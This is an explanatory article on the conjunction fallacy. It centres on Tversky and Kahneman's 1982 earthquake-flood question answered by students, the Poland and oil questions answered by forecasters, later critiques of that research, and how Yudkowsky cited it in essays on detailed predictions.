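# The California earthquake flood question and the conjunction fallacy among forecasters

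## What Tversky and Kahneman asked, and who answered

The California earthquake flood question is a pair of survey items from an experiment on how people judge probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky, of Stanford University, and Daniel Kahneman, of the University of British Columbia, gave it to undergraduates in April 1982. Half of the students estimated the probability of "a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983" that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California in 1983 "causing a flood" with the same death toll. A flood caused by a California earthquake is one kind of North American flood, so it cannot be more likely than a North American flood from any cause. Yet the students' estimates averaged 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

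Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, published this result alongside a study of professional forecasters. The forecasters made the same kind of error, but about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union and a fall in American oil consumption. Later writers, including the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have used both studies to warn about detailed predictions, and the two are easy to confuse. The flood question was answered by students, and no published figures show forecasters answering it.

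### The conjunction rule

The students' estimates broke the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can never be more probable than A or more probable than B. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The rule comes from counting possibilities. Imagine every way the year 1983 might have gone, and draw a ring around all the versions in which a flood drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America. Some of those floods come from hurricanes, some from rivers, some from failed dams. The versions of 1983 in which a California earthquake causes such a flood all lie inside the ring, because each of them contains such a flood. Whatever probability a person gives to that inner group, the whole ring must have at least as much:

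P(any such flood) = P(a California earthquake causes one) + P(one happens, but no California earthquake causes one)

The last term can be tiny. It cannot be less than zero. (The nesting does assume that readers place the flood in North America, and not, say, on the far side of the Pacific. Most people would read it that way.)

Nobody in 1982 knew the true probability of a flood in 1983, but a researcher can use the conjunction rule to find a fault in a set of estimates without knowing the correct figures. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge may reasonably give different probabilities to the same event, and that outside games of chance and random sampling there is often no correct figure to check them against. Probability theory only restricts how a person's estimates may relate to each other. The rule also holds whether or not the two events influence each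 other, so it applies even to someone who strongly believes that earthquakes cause floods.

### Direct and indirect tests

The best-known problem in the 1983 paper concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the second option.

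This is a direct test, in which the same person judges both the conjunction and its part. In an indirect test, one group judges the conjunction and another judges the part. Tversky and Kahneman call it a conjunction fallacy when someone who compares both statements violates the rule, and a conjunction error when the researcher infers a violation by comparing separate groups. They do not always keep to this distinction (they report "conjunction errors" in a question about heart attacks where each person saw both options), and later writers often use "fallacy" for both. By the strict usage, the flood question produced a conjunction error.

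Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for judgments that most people would admit, after an explanation, were real mistakes they should have known how to avoid. A student who saw only the earthquake item had no second answer to compare with it, and so no inconsistency to admit. The flood question can show only that two groups drawn from the same population gave answers that one person could not consistently hold.

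The paper has no direct test of whether the same students would have corrected themselves if they had seen both flood items, and the Linda problem gives mixed guidance. In the main Linda study, undergraduates without statistical training ranked a list of statements about Linda from most to least probable. When the list contained both critical statements, the feminist bank teller received an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where a lower number means more probable, and 89% of the students ranked the conjunction as the more probable of the two. When separate groups each saw only one of the critical statements, the average ranks were the same. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to follow the conjunction rule when they could compare the statements, and the comparison made no difference. But when 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the two statements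 in a plainer version, only 36% broke the rule. So a conjunction error between groups sometimes goes with widespread individual violations, and how widespread depends on the format and on who is answering.

### The students and the flood

The flood question was one of several that 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia answered about events in 1983. Each question had one version with only the basic outcome and another with a more detailed scenario leading to that outcome. Different students saw the two versions. They answered on a nine-category scale of "less than .01%", .1%, .5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and "50% or more".

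The averages of 3.1% and 2.2% are geometric means. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product. If three students answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the product is 1 and its cube root is also 1, so the geometric mean is 1%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, nearly all of it due to the student who said 10%. The geometric mean keeps a few high answers from dominating the average on a scale where each step multiplies the last, from hundredths of a percent to 50%. Calculating it requires an exact number for every category, but the two end categories have none. Tversky and Kahneman do not state what values they used for them, so the second digit of these averages deserves little weight.

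The significance test avoids that problem. The Mann-Whitney test pools and ranks both groups' answers, then checks whether one group's answers rank higher than chance would readily explain. The result was p < .01, which means that if the two versions drew the same spread of answers, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a hundred.

If one person held both averages as beliefs, those beliefs would be inconsistent. The average was 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for any flood, but the chance of any flood must be at least 3.1% because it includes the earthquake flood. The averages leave a probability of minus 0.9% for floods caused by hurricanes, rivers and everything else.

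The estimate for a deadly flood caused by a California earthquake was 3.1%, about 1.4 times the 2.2% that another group gave for a flood this deadly from any cause. Raising the lower estimate by a factor of 1.4 would remove the contradiction only for someone who thought no other cause was possible. Anyone else would need a larger correction. Tversky and Kahneman make this point about a different task, in which people estimated how many seven-letter words of two kinds would appear in a few pages of a novel. Estimates for words ending in "ing" were about three times as high as estimates for words with "n" in the sixth place, though every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" there. Tripling the lower estimate would remove the contradiction, but someone who believed that only half of the "n" words end in "ing" would need to multiply it by six. Similarly, a student who thought California earthquakes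 accounted for half the risk of a flood this deadly, and who estimated that half at 3.1%, should have given 6.2% for a flood from any cause.

None of this shows how many students held contradictory beliefs. Costello and Watts (2012) note in *Surprisingly Rational* that averages can break the conjunction rule when very few individuals do, and can obey it when many individuals break it. Suppose four people judge both floods. Three of them give 2% to any flood and 1% to the earthquake flood, and the fourth gives 1% to any flood and 25% to the earthquake flood. The geometric means are about 1.7% for any flood and 2.2% for the earthquake flood, so the averages show a conjunction error even though three of the four people were consistent. One extreme answer like this probably doesn't explain the flood result, because the Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the answers, and a 25% counts no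 more than a 5% with the same rank. But because the test compares groups, it can't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

Tversky and Kahneman say they saw the same pattern in the other problems they gave these students, but they don't include the wording or numbers for those problems.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman used the same design and response scale with 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts who worked for industry, universities or research institutes. Their jobs involved forecasting and planning, and many had used scenarios, which describe a future outcome and the steps that lead to it.

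One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend all diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. An invasion seemed plausible at the time, since Poland's government had imposed martial law the previous December. The geometric mean of the estimates was .14% (roughly 1 in 700) for the suspension alone and .47% (roughly 1 in 210) for the invasion and suspension together. The difference was again significant at p < .01 on the Mann-Whitney test.

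The other published pair was about oil. The forecasters gave a probability of .22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption in 1983, and .36% to a dramatic rise in oil prices together with the same drop. Tversky and Kahneman report that this difference was also statistically significant.

| Question | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with added event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 245 undergraduates, April 1982 | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
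| Poland | 115 congress participants, July 1982 | .14% | .47% | 3.4 |
| Oil | The same congress participants | .22% | .36% | 1.6 |

Coherent estimates must follow the same rule here as in the flood question. If there is a .47% chance that an invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations both happen, then the chance of a suspension, with or without an invasion, is at least .47%. The possibility of a suspension for some other reason would make it higher.

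The direction of the error is much better established than its size, so the ratio column doesn't show that the forecasters did worse than the students. The two groups had no published question in common, and any difference between them could come from the events they judged. The ratios also depend on the answer scale. One step multiplies the estimate by five near the forecasters' answers on Poland (from .1% to .5%), but by two and a half near the students' answers on the flood (from 2% to 5%). Measured in steps, the Poland gap is about three quarters of a step, and the flood and oil gaps are each about a third. Measured in percentage points, the flood gap is the largest of the three. The forecasters' averages are also close to the bottom of the scale, where the value chosen for "less than .01%" matters most.

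These three pairs also do not measure how often forecasters err in ordinary work. Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to bring out conjunction errors, and they warn that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. The Istanbul study does show that this group made the error despite their professional experience when each person saw only one version.

### Did forecasters ever answer the flood question?

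The 1983 paper contains no flood estimates from forecasters, but Tversky and Kahneman could have given the flood question to the Istanbul participants and not published the results. They tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems over the whole project, and they describe the published results as a "representative though not exhaustive summary". A manuscript of the article, Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), survives as a June 1983 technical report for the US Office of Naval Research. It would be a natural place for extra data, but its passage on forecasting matches the published one. In both versions, the students answered the flood question, the forecasters answered the questions about Poland and oil, and the figures are the same.

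The subjects in the flood experiment were undergraduates, although the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb writes in *The Black Swan* (2007) that "the subjects were forecasting professionals". The mistake is understandable. In the 1983 paper, the account of the Istanbul congress directly follows the flood result and includes the remark that the design and scales were the same as before, so a hurried reader could assume the questions were the same too.

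Taleb's account is also unclear about the design. He says that subjects had to imagine both floods and estimate their likelihood, and that they found the general flood less likely than the earthquake flood, which reads as if each person had compared the two. But each student saw only one version, and Tversky and Kahneman compared the estimates. Together, the two changes turn a conjunction error among students into a conjunction fallacy among experts, which is a stronger finding than the flood question produced. The Poland and oil questions are better citations for evidence about forecasters, although they were also indirect tests.

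## Why naming a cause raised the estimates, and whether that was an error

The usual explanation of the Linda result does not directly apply to the flood question. Linda's description makes her sound like a feminist, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than the bank teller. The flood question has no such description, but the earthquake supplies a way for the flood to happen. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people sense how strongly a cause leads to an effect, and that this impression raises their estimate of the chance that both will occur.

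### How a cause pulls an estimate up

Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea with a question about heart attacks. They told 115 undergraduates that a health survey covered men of all ages in British Columbia, and that Mr. F. had been picked at random from the list. They then asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was wrongly chosen by 58% of the students. In another version, given to 90 people, the second option was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and that Mr. G., an unrelated man from the same survey, was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%.

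Both versions combine a heart attack with an age over 55, and each part has the same probability in both. If people were just averaging the two probabilities, they would err equally often in both versions. The link between a man's age and his own heart attack roughly doubled the error rate, but it can't explain why 29% of people erred without it.

Those people saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman's question about a murder is closer in design to the flood question, because separate groups judged its two versions. It described Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and 171 students ranked four possible findings of a police investigation by probability. For half of the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee, and for the rest it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Students ranked the killing with a motive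 as more probable on average (2.90 against 3.17, where lower means more probable). Half of those who saw that version ranked it as more probable than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the version without a motive.

Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a cause or motive tends to raise estimates when it explains the outcome reasonably well, seems fairly likely, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. A California earthquake seems to qualify, because people were expecting one and a question about floods does not usually make anyone think of earthquakes. The oil question fits less well, because someone who reads about a 30% drop in oil consumption will probably think of a price rise anyway. Tversky and Kahneman guess that this is why the oil effect was smaller than the Poland effect.

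They also suggest how the impression of a strong cause becomes a number. The correct calculation has two parts:

P(earthquake and flood) = P(earthquake) × P(flood, given the earthquake)

Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance of a huge earthquake next year, and a 20% chance that such an earthquake would cause a deadly flood. The student should then put the chance of both happening at 1%. But the 20% is the more natural figure to think about, and on this account it acts as an anchor, a starting value that pulls the final answer towards it, so the student might answer 3%.

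Some evidence comes from a version of the health survey that asked for percentages. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The students who made this error put the combination at 45% on average. Another group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and averaged 59%. If everyone who made the error had misread their question as the one the other group answered, the two averages should match. Anchoring would produce the lower average, but a mixture of students who misread the question and students who didn't could too.

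Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Two descriptions of the same event can then get different probabilities. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which the theory calls support. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

"A flood" and "a flood from a hurricane, a failed dam, an earthquake or anything else" describe the same event, but the longer description brings more cases to mind. If the support for a flood rises from 2 to 4 while the support for no flood stays at 98, the judged probability rises from 2% to about 3.9%. The flood result is more extreme because the earthquake group read about only one cause and still gave higher estimates than the group that read about the whole category.

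Perhaps the students took the mention of an earthquake as a hint that the researchers considered it likely. Tversky and Koehler checked for this kind of hint in their own work by having people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could think their own phone number was a hint, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

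### Was anyone wrong?

A reader who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the plain option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviewed attempts to measure how many readers do this and put the share at 20% to 50%. If students had likewise taken "flood" to mean a flood without an earthquake, their answers would not break the conjunction rule. But the students who judged the plain flood never saw the earthquake version, so they had no contrast to prompt that reading.

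Even when people see both versions of a forecast, they sometimes judge the more detailed one more probable. In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. A different group of 56 students marked which statements fitted each possible result of the match. With very few exceptions, they counted matches that Borg came back to win as matches in which he lost the first set.

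Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, accepts that separate groups could not have drawn this contrast but raises a different objection. The flood group may never have thought of an earthquake causing a flood. They may have tried to remember ordinary floods with so many deaths, failed, and given a low answer. The question gave the earthquake group that idea, so they may have more or less assumed the link and answered with roughly their estimate for a deadly earthquake. Loosemore offers this as a possibility that someone would have to test.

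Part of this story describes a mistake, because anyone who assumes that the earthquake will cause the flood has failed to multiply the chance of an earthquake by the chance that it causes a flood. Tversky and Kahneman think something close to this happened. The rest of the objection is sound, and they themselves call the earthquake a "reminder" when explaining the flood result. A student who has forgotten about earthquakes and a student who has just read about one can give different answers without either being inconsistent.

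The same objection applies to the Poland question. Suppose an invasion was the only likely cause of a break in relations, and none of the forecasters would have thought of it unprompted. Those who read about the invasion then had a good reason to give a higher estimate. The others failed to imagine an invasion, which is a serious fault in a forecaster but does not break a rule of probability.

Still, at least one of the averages was wrong, because the reminder gave students no new information about 1983, and an earthquake in California was equally likely whichever version they read. Tversky and Kahneman don't say which average was wrong. They describe a general tendency to overestimate events that come easily to mind, to underestimate events that don't, or both. The experiment had no third group that thought about hurricanes, dams and earthquakes before estimating the chance of any flood.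 If such a group's average had been well above 3.1%, forgetting would be a good explanation of the gap.

Comparisons between separate groups can also mislead because people may use the same scale differently. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had one group rate how large the number 9 is and another group rate 221, and 9 got the higher ratings. The number 9 looks big next to the small numbers it brings to mind, while 221 looks small next to larger ones. In the same way, students might have compared the earthquake flood with other effects of earthquakes, and the plain flood with other floods.

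Percentages give some protection, since 5% is supposed to mean the same thing for any event. Birnbaum's effect also disappears when people use a 1,000-point scale instead of a 10-point one. Separate groups can still make the error when the answers are counts. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the seven-letter-word task for 2,000 words of a novel. One group estimated 425 "ing" words, and another estimated 212 words with "n" in the sixth place. A third group, who judged both kinds, estimated 282 "ing" words and 457 with "n" in the sixth place, and only 26% broke the conjunction rule.

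The protection is incomplete because few people have much sense of the difference between a 2% and a 5% chance of a catastrophe. The middle of the nine categories on the students' scale was 2%, and both of their averages are close to that. Some students may have read the scale as running from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and picked something near the middle. That makes the size of both averages doubtful, but it would explain the gap between them only if "unlikely" meant something different for floods and for earthquakes, which is Birnbaum's point. The forecasters' averages were all below 0.5%, so a drift towards the middle can't explain them.

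### How often does a flood kill a thousand people?

The earthquake version also narrowed the location, from a flood "somewhere in North America" to one caused by an earthquake in California. Students in Vancouver may have found California easier to picture than a whole continent, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the place from the effect of the cause.

The students may also have understood "flood" differently depending on which version they saw. An earthquake could drown people by breaking a dam or raising a tsunami, but a student who saw only the plain version may have been thinking of floods from rain and rivers. If those students weren't counting earthquake floods, the two averages don't contradict each other.

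History allows a rough check on both figures. In the hundred years to 1982 the United States had at least three disasters in which floodwater killed most of a death toll above 1,000:

- In 1889 a dam failed above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and about 2,200 people died.
- In 1900 a hurricane flooded Galveston, Texas, and killed at least 6,000.
- In 1928 a hurricane drove Lake Okeechobee over its banks in Florida and killed about 2,500.

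Three disasters in a hundred years is a rate of 3% a year. If hurricanes don't count as floods, only Johnstown remains and the rate is 1%. Geographers include Central America and the Caribbean in North America. Hurricane Flora killed thousands of people in Haiti and Cuba in 1963, and Hurricane Fifi killed thousands in Honduras in 1974, so including those regions raises the rate to at least 5%.

The word "drown" has the opposite effect, because hurricanes also kill people through wind, debris and landslides. Hurricane Katrina killed well over 1,000 people in 2005, but whether 1,000 of them drowned depends on how one classifies the deaths.

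No California earthquake in that century caused a flood on this scale. If the chance had been 3.1% every year, the probability of a hundred years without one would be only about 4% (0.969^100 ≈ 0.04). This is weak evidence, because far fewer people lived below large dams for much of the century. The San Fernando earthquake of February 1971 also came close to causing such a flood. A large part of the Lower San Fernando Dam slid into its reservoir, leaving only a few feet of broken earth to hold back the water, and the authorities evacuated about 80,000 people living below it.

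Even allowing for that, the earthquake group's average of 3.1% looks too high for a single year. The flood group's 2.2% falls within the 1% to 5% range that different definitions give, so the earthquake group's average looks further off, at least if North America means the United States and Canada. If Central America and the Caribbean count, the flood group's average was probably too low as well.

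### Asking for numbers of people

Small changes to the questions can remove much of the error. In the health survey, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages of the men surveyed. Tversky and Kahneman told another 117 students that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many fell into each category, and only 25% made it. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before they judged the combination. With percentages, the same extra question lowered the rate to 31%. Tversky and Kahneman think counts lead people to picture individual men, which makes it easy to see that the older men with heart attacks are among the men with heart attacks.

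Hertwig and Gigerenzer give more weight to the word "probability", which in ordinary speech can also mean plausibility or credibility. They had 18 students paraphrase the word as it appears in the Linda problem, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Asking "how many" leaves less room for interpretation. When students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, 3 out of 23 broke the rule. The result was similar, 4 out of 25, when the figure of 200 was left out and the description applied to Linda alone. But when the problem restored the 200 women, made Linda a random pick from among them, and asked for probabilities, 16 out of 24 broke the rule.

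The error rate fell similarly on a forecasting question, a version of the Borg problem updated to be about the tennis player Boris Becker. It was 14 out of 24 with probabilities and 2 out of 23 with frequencies.

These results are good evidence that the word matters in the Linda problem, but the evidence is weaker for the health survey. Hertwig and Gigerenzer compare the 25% error rate for counts with the 58% for the version that asked which statement was "more probable". But the version with the 65% error rate asked for percentages and did not use the word "probable", and they themselves class "percentage" as a mathematical meaning. When Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) had people bet on statements that were unambiguously conjunctions, the fallacy was as frequent as under the usual probability instructions, so an ambiguous word can't be the whole explanation.

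In all of these comparisons of wording, each person judged both the part and the combination. Asking for counts helps much less when separate groups judge them, as in the flood question. Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1996 that most people who gave counts for both Linda items obeyed the rule, but separate groups still broke it. Ralph Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is either one or the other, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues.

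Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tested the objection in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Hertwig and Kahneman, who disagreed, designed the experiments together, and Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. They added the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "either bank tellers or feminists". *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main comparison online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Different people judged each description, and some also judged unrelated "filler" items such as "high school teachers".

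| Experiment | Filler items | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The clearer phrase removed the effect only in experiment 2, where people had no other item to compare with. Kahneman wrote that this was a complete surprise. He inferred that people who see a single item read it more analytically, while Hertwig took the result as support for his point about "and". The replication also used no filler items and had more than twice as many people in each group. The effect appeared with both phrases, which is evidence against both explanations of experiment 2.

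But the replication also included a sketch of James, an artistic dropout from a bohemian family, and the effect did not appear in his case. People estimated that 18.4 out of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were "Republicans and artists". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist. Asking for counts evidently neither prevents nor guarantees the error in comparisons between groups.

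Both studies used sketches of people, so we don't know whether asking for counts would close the gap between two groups judging floods. A forecasting question would also need something to count, most obviously a hundred years like 1983. Students who forgot about earthquakes when they imagined one such year could easily forget about them when imagining a hundred.

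## How Yudkowsky used the flood and Poland questions

Loosemore objected to the flood question in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had just quoted it in a message about the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky wrote about the conjunction fallacy again in three essays in 2007 and a book chapter in 2008. The essays and the chapter's section on the fallacy use the Poland question, which professional forecasters did answer, instead of the flood question.

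### The message about Kurzweil

In May 2006 a member of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence and other far-reaching technologies, asked Yudkowsky what he thought of Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecasts that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and gradually merge with them. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (2006) with a section of a draft book chapter on cognitive biases, followed by material he had cut from an earlier draft. The section includes the Poland question, and the cut material includes the flood question, which he correctly says undergraduates answered. He had cut the question before Loosemore objected, so the objection can't have been the reason.

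Yudkowsky explains the flood result by saying that the earthquake flood sounds more plausible because California is famous for earthquakes and North America is not famous for floods. He adds that a detail can make an event more vivid, or supply a cause "where no cause comes readily to mind". Tversky and Kahneman give a similar explanation, and so does Loosemore, though Loosemore is less ready to call the result a mistake.

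Yudkowsky then turned to Kurzweil, whose broad predictions he thought were probable but whose particular justifications he thought were improbable. "Someone will create AI" must be at least as probable as "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain", because the second is one way for the first to come true. His largest criticism of Kurzweil's book was that it has "far, far too many details to be true".

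He also saw the weakness in this criticism. Unless he picked out a detail and argued that it was wrong, he wrote, the same could be said of a detailed physics textbook. If a textbook makes 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, but each one is still 99.9% likely to be true. Showing that a book probably contains a mistake somewhere doesn't cast doubt on its main conclusion unless the critic also shows that the conclusion depends on the doubtful details.

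Loosemore defended futurists on similar grounds, arguing that they often list likely contributing factors, or several partly independent arguments, without meaning that all of them must hold. If three independent routes to human-level AI each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 2.7%, but the chance that at least one does is about 66%. If reverse-engineering the brain is just one such route, mentioning it does not make the arrival of AI any less likely. Yudkowsky's criticism works better against his other example, in which people become superintelligent by merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces and later through medical nanotechnology, because there the details are part of the prediction.

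### The reply to Loosemore

The two men resumed their argument in August, and much of it concerned a bet that Tversky and Kahneman had offered to students. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green roll in front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. In 20 rolls, the shorter sequence appears about 12.5% of the time and the longer one about 8%. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which has a higher proportion of green.

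Loosemore tried the problem and made the same choice, because he had noticed the proportions of green and red but missed the difference in length. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006) that this was the standard result and the standard explanation for it: people judge a sequence's probability by how well it represents the die. Loosemore had suggested that such habits might belong to a powerful way of thinking that is useful elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that they often give useful results, and said that researchers study the mistakes to find out how the habits work.

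Yudkowsky did not answer the objection to the flood question. The part of his first reply that he quotes in August deals only with Linda. In it, he says that experimenters had long since ruled out Loosemore's reading of "bank teller". The rest of the August message defends the research in general. The die experiment does not answer the flood objection either, because each student saw both sequences and had everything needed to compare them, while a student asked about floods had to think of the possible causes unaided. The next day Loosemore posted his whole objection again, including the part about the flood, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

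### The essays of 2007

Yudkowsky published the three essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, and they are now on LessWrong. In *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007), he presents the Poland question as evidence about forecasting. He points out that each group of analysts saw only one statement, so the group asked about a suspension of relations could not have taken it to mean "suspension but no invasion". This rules out the most common objection to the Linda problem, but not Loosemore's.

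*Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)* (2007) defends the experiments against readers who thought the subjects had merely misunderstood. Its best evidence comes from 103 physicians, whom Tversky and Kahneman asked to rank patients' possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians who saw both options ranked the typical and unusual symptoms together as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. When separate groups judged the two options, the combination still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 2.8 against 4.3 for the unusual symptom alone.

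The physicians had not misread the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had interpreted it, and 60 said they had taken each symptom as one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. These results are stronger evidence of expert error than the Poland question, because individual physicians contradicted themselves in their own field.

The evidence for representativeness is also strong in these problems. Another group of physicians ranked the symptoms by how typical they were of each condition, and these rankings correlated above 0.95 with the probability rankings on all five problems. The correlation for the Linda problem was 0.99. Yudkowsky cites no such ratings for the Poland question, which has no description for the invasion to resemble.

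### Turning the result into advice

The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of the question, so they could not correct their answers by comparing the two. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky says they should have noticed the word "and", been alarmed by it, and cut their estimates by "a factor of four, at least".

The figure roughly fits the gap between the Poland averages but would be excessive for the oil question. It is also appropriate only if the lower average was right. A reader who commented on *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that someone who knows that details inflate estimates still doesn't know how much to subtract, or whether the detailed estimate is too high or the plain one too low.

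Yudkowsky's second suggestion applies to the plain estimate, which was about the United States and the Soviet Union breaking off relations for any reason. The forecasters could have listed possible reasons, and a forecaster who did this might well have thought of Poland. So the suggestion also deals with the problem Loosemore raised, although Yudkowsky doesn't present it that way.

He also recommends asking where each detail came from. If a story has China starting a nanotechnological war, for example, a reader could ask how the author knows it will be China. Yudkowsky once spoke to an admirer of a theory in which universes reproduce through black holes that advanced civilisations manufacture. Even with evidence that universes reproduce, the black holes and the civilisations would each need their own evidence.

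His last piece of advice is to add up improbabilities instead of averaging them. He measures the "absurdity" of a claim in bits:

absurdity = −log₂(probability)

A probability of 1/2 is 1 bit, 1/4 is 2 bits and 1/16 is 4 bits, so adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky gives the cut in aid 1 bit and the support for unwed mothers 4 bits, which makes 5 bits together, or a probability of 1/32 (about 3%). Someone who averaged the two probabilities would get 28%, far more than the 6% for supporting unwed mothers alone, so adding a likely detail can make an unlikely claim seem more probable.

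The same calculation shows how quickly a forecast becomes less likely as it gains ordinary details. If a forecast has five independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yet each detail seems safe, and their average probability is still 80%.

But each 80% has to be the chance that a detail comes true given that the earlier ones have. If the first detail is 80% likely and each later one is 95% likely given the earlier ones, the whole forecast has a 65% chance. Ignoring such links makes the answer too low, and Yudkowsky later named a version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

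A cruder check needs no assumption about how the details are related. In the material he posted in 2006, Yudkowsky quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who wrote that a narrative cannot be more probable than its weakest link. If one of the five details has a 10% chance of happening, the forecast has at most a 10% chance, however convincing the other four are.

### Did the fallacy survive every test?

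Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* was published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In it, he restored the bet on the die but not the flood question. He also added a defence that the May 2006 draft lacked, and wrote that the conjunction fallacy "has survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it".

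The bet is good evidence against the two misreadings Yudkowsky discusses there: that people take "bank teller" to exclude feminists, and that they judge how well the description would fit a bank teller rather than how likely Linda is to be one. But his claim is too strong, because when Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked for counts, few of the students who judged both descriptions of Linda broke the rule. The test was designed to challenge the standard account.

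Yudkowsky replied to this criticism in the comments on *Conjunction Controversy*, saying that, as he understood it, most of the field considered further experiments to have refuted Gigerenzer's critiques. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) had argued in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that frequency estimates are also subject to large biases. The evidence mostly supports them when separate groups each see one description, but people who see both descriptions still do better when asked for frequencies.

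Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) repeated one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with small payments for correct answers, and significantly fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy than in the original. The rate fell dramatically when people could consult each other. Forecasters usually have both advantages, so a survey they answer alone and unpaid may exaggerate how often they make the error at work.

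A more defensible claim would be that no single misreading explains all the results. Even this claim would not settle the flood and Poland questions, because none of these experiments tested whether the added cause worked as a reminder.

### Safety plans and reassurances

Yudkowsky's chapter also cites a 1993 study of insurance by Eric Johnson and colleagues. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, one group offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the entire trip. Cover for the entire trip includes everything in the other two policies, so it can't be worth less to the same person, but the average offer for it was less than half the offer for the flight home. These were separate groups again, and a flight may have brought terrorism to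 mind more readily than a trip did, though forgetting a danger can do as much harm as misjudging it when someone is deciding what to protect against.

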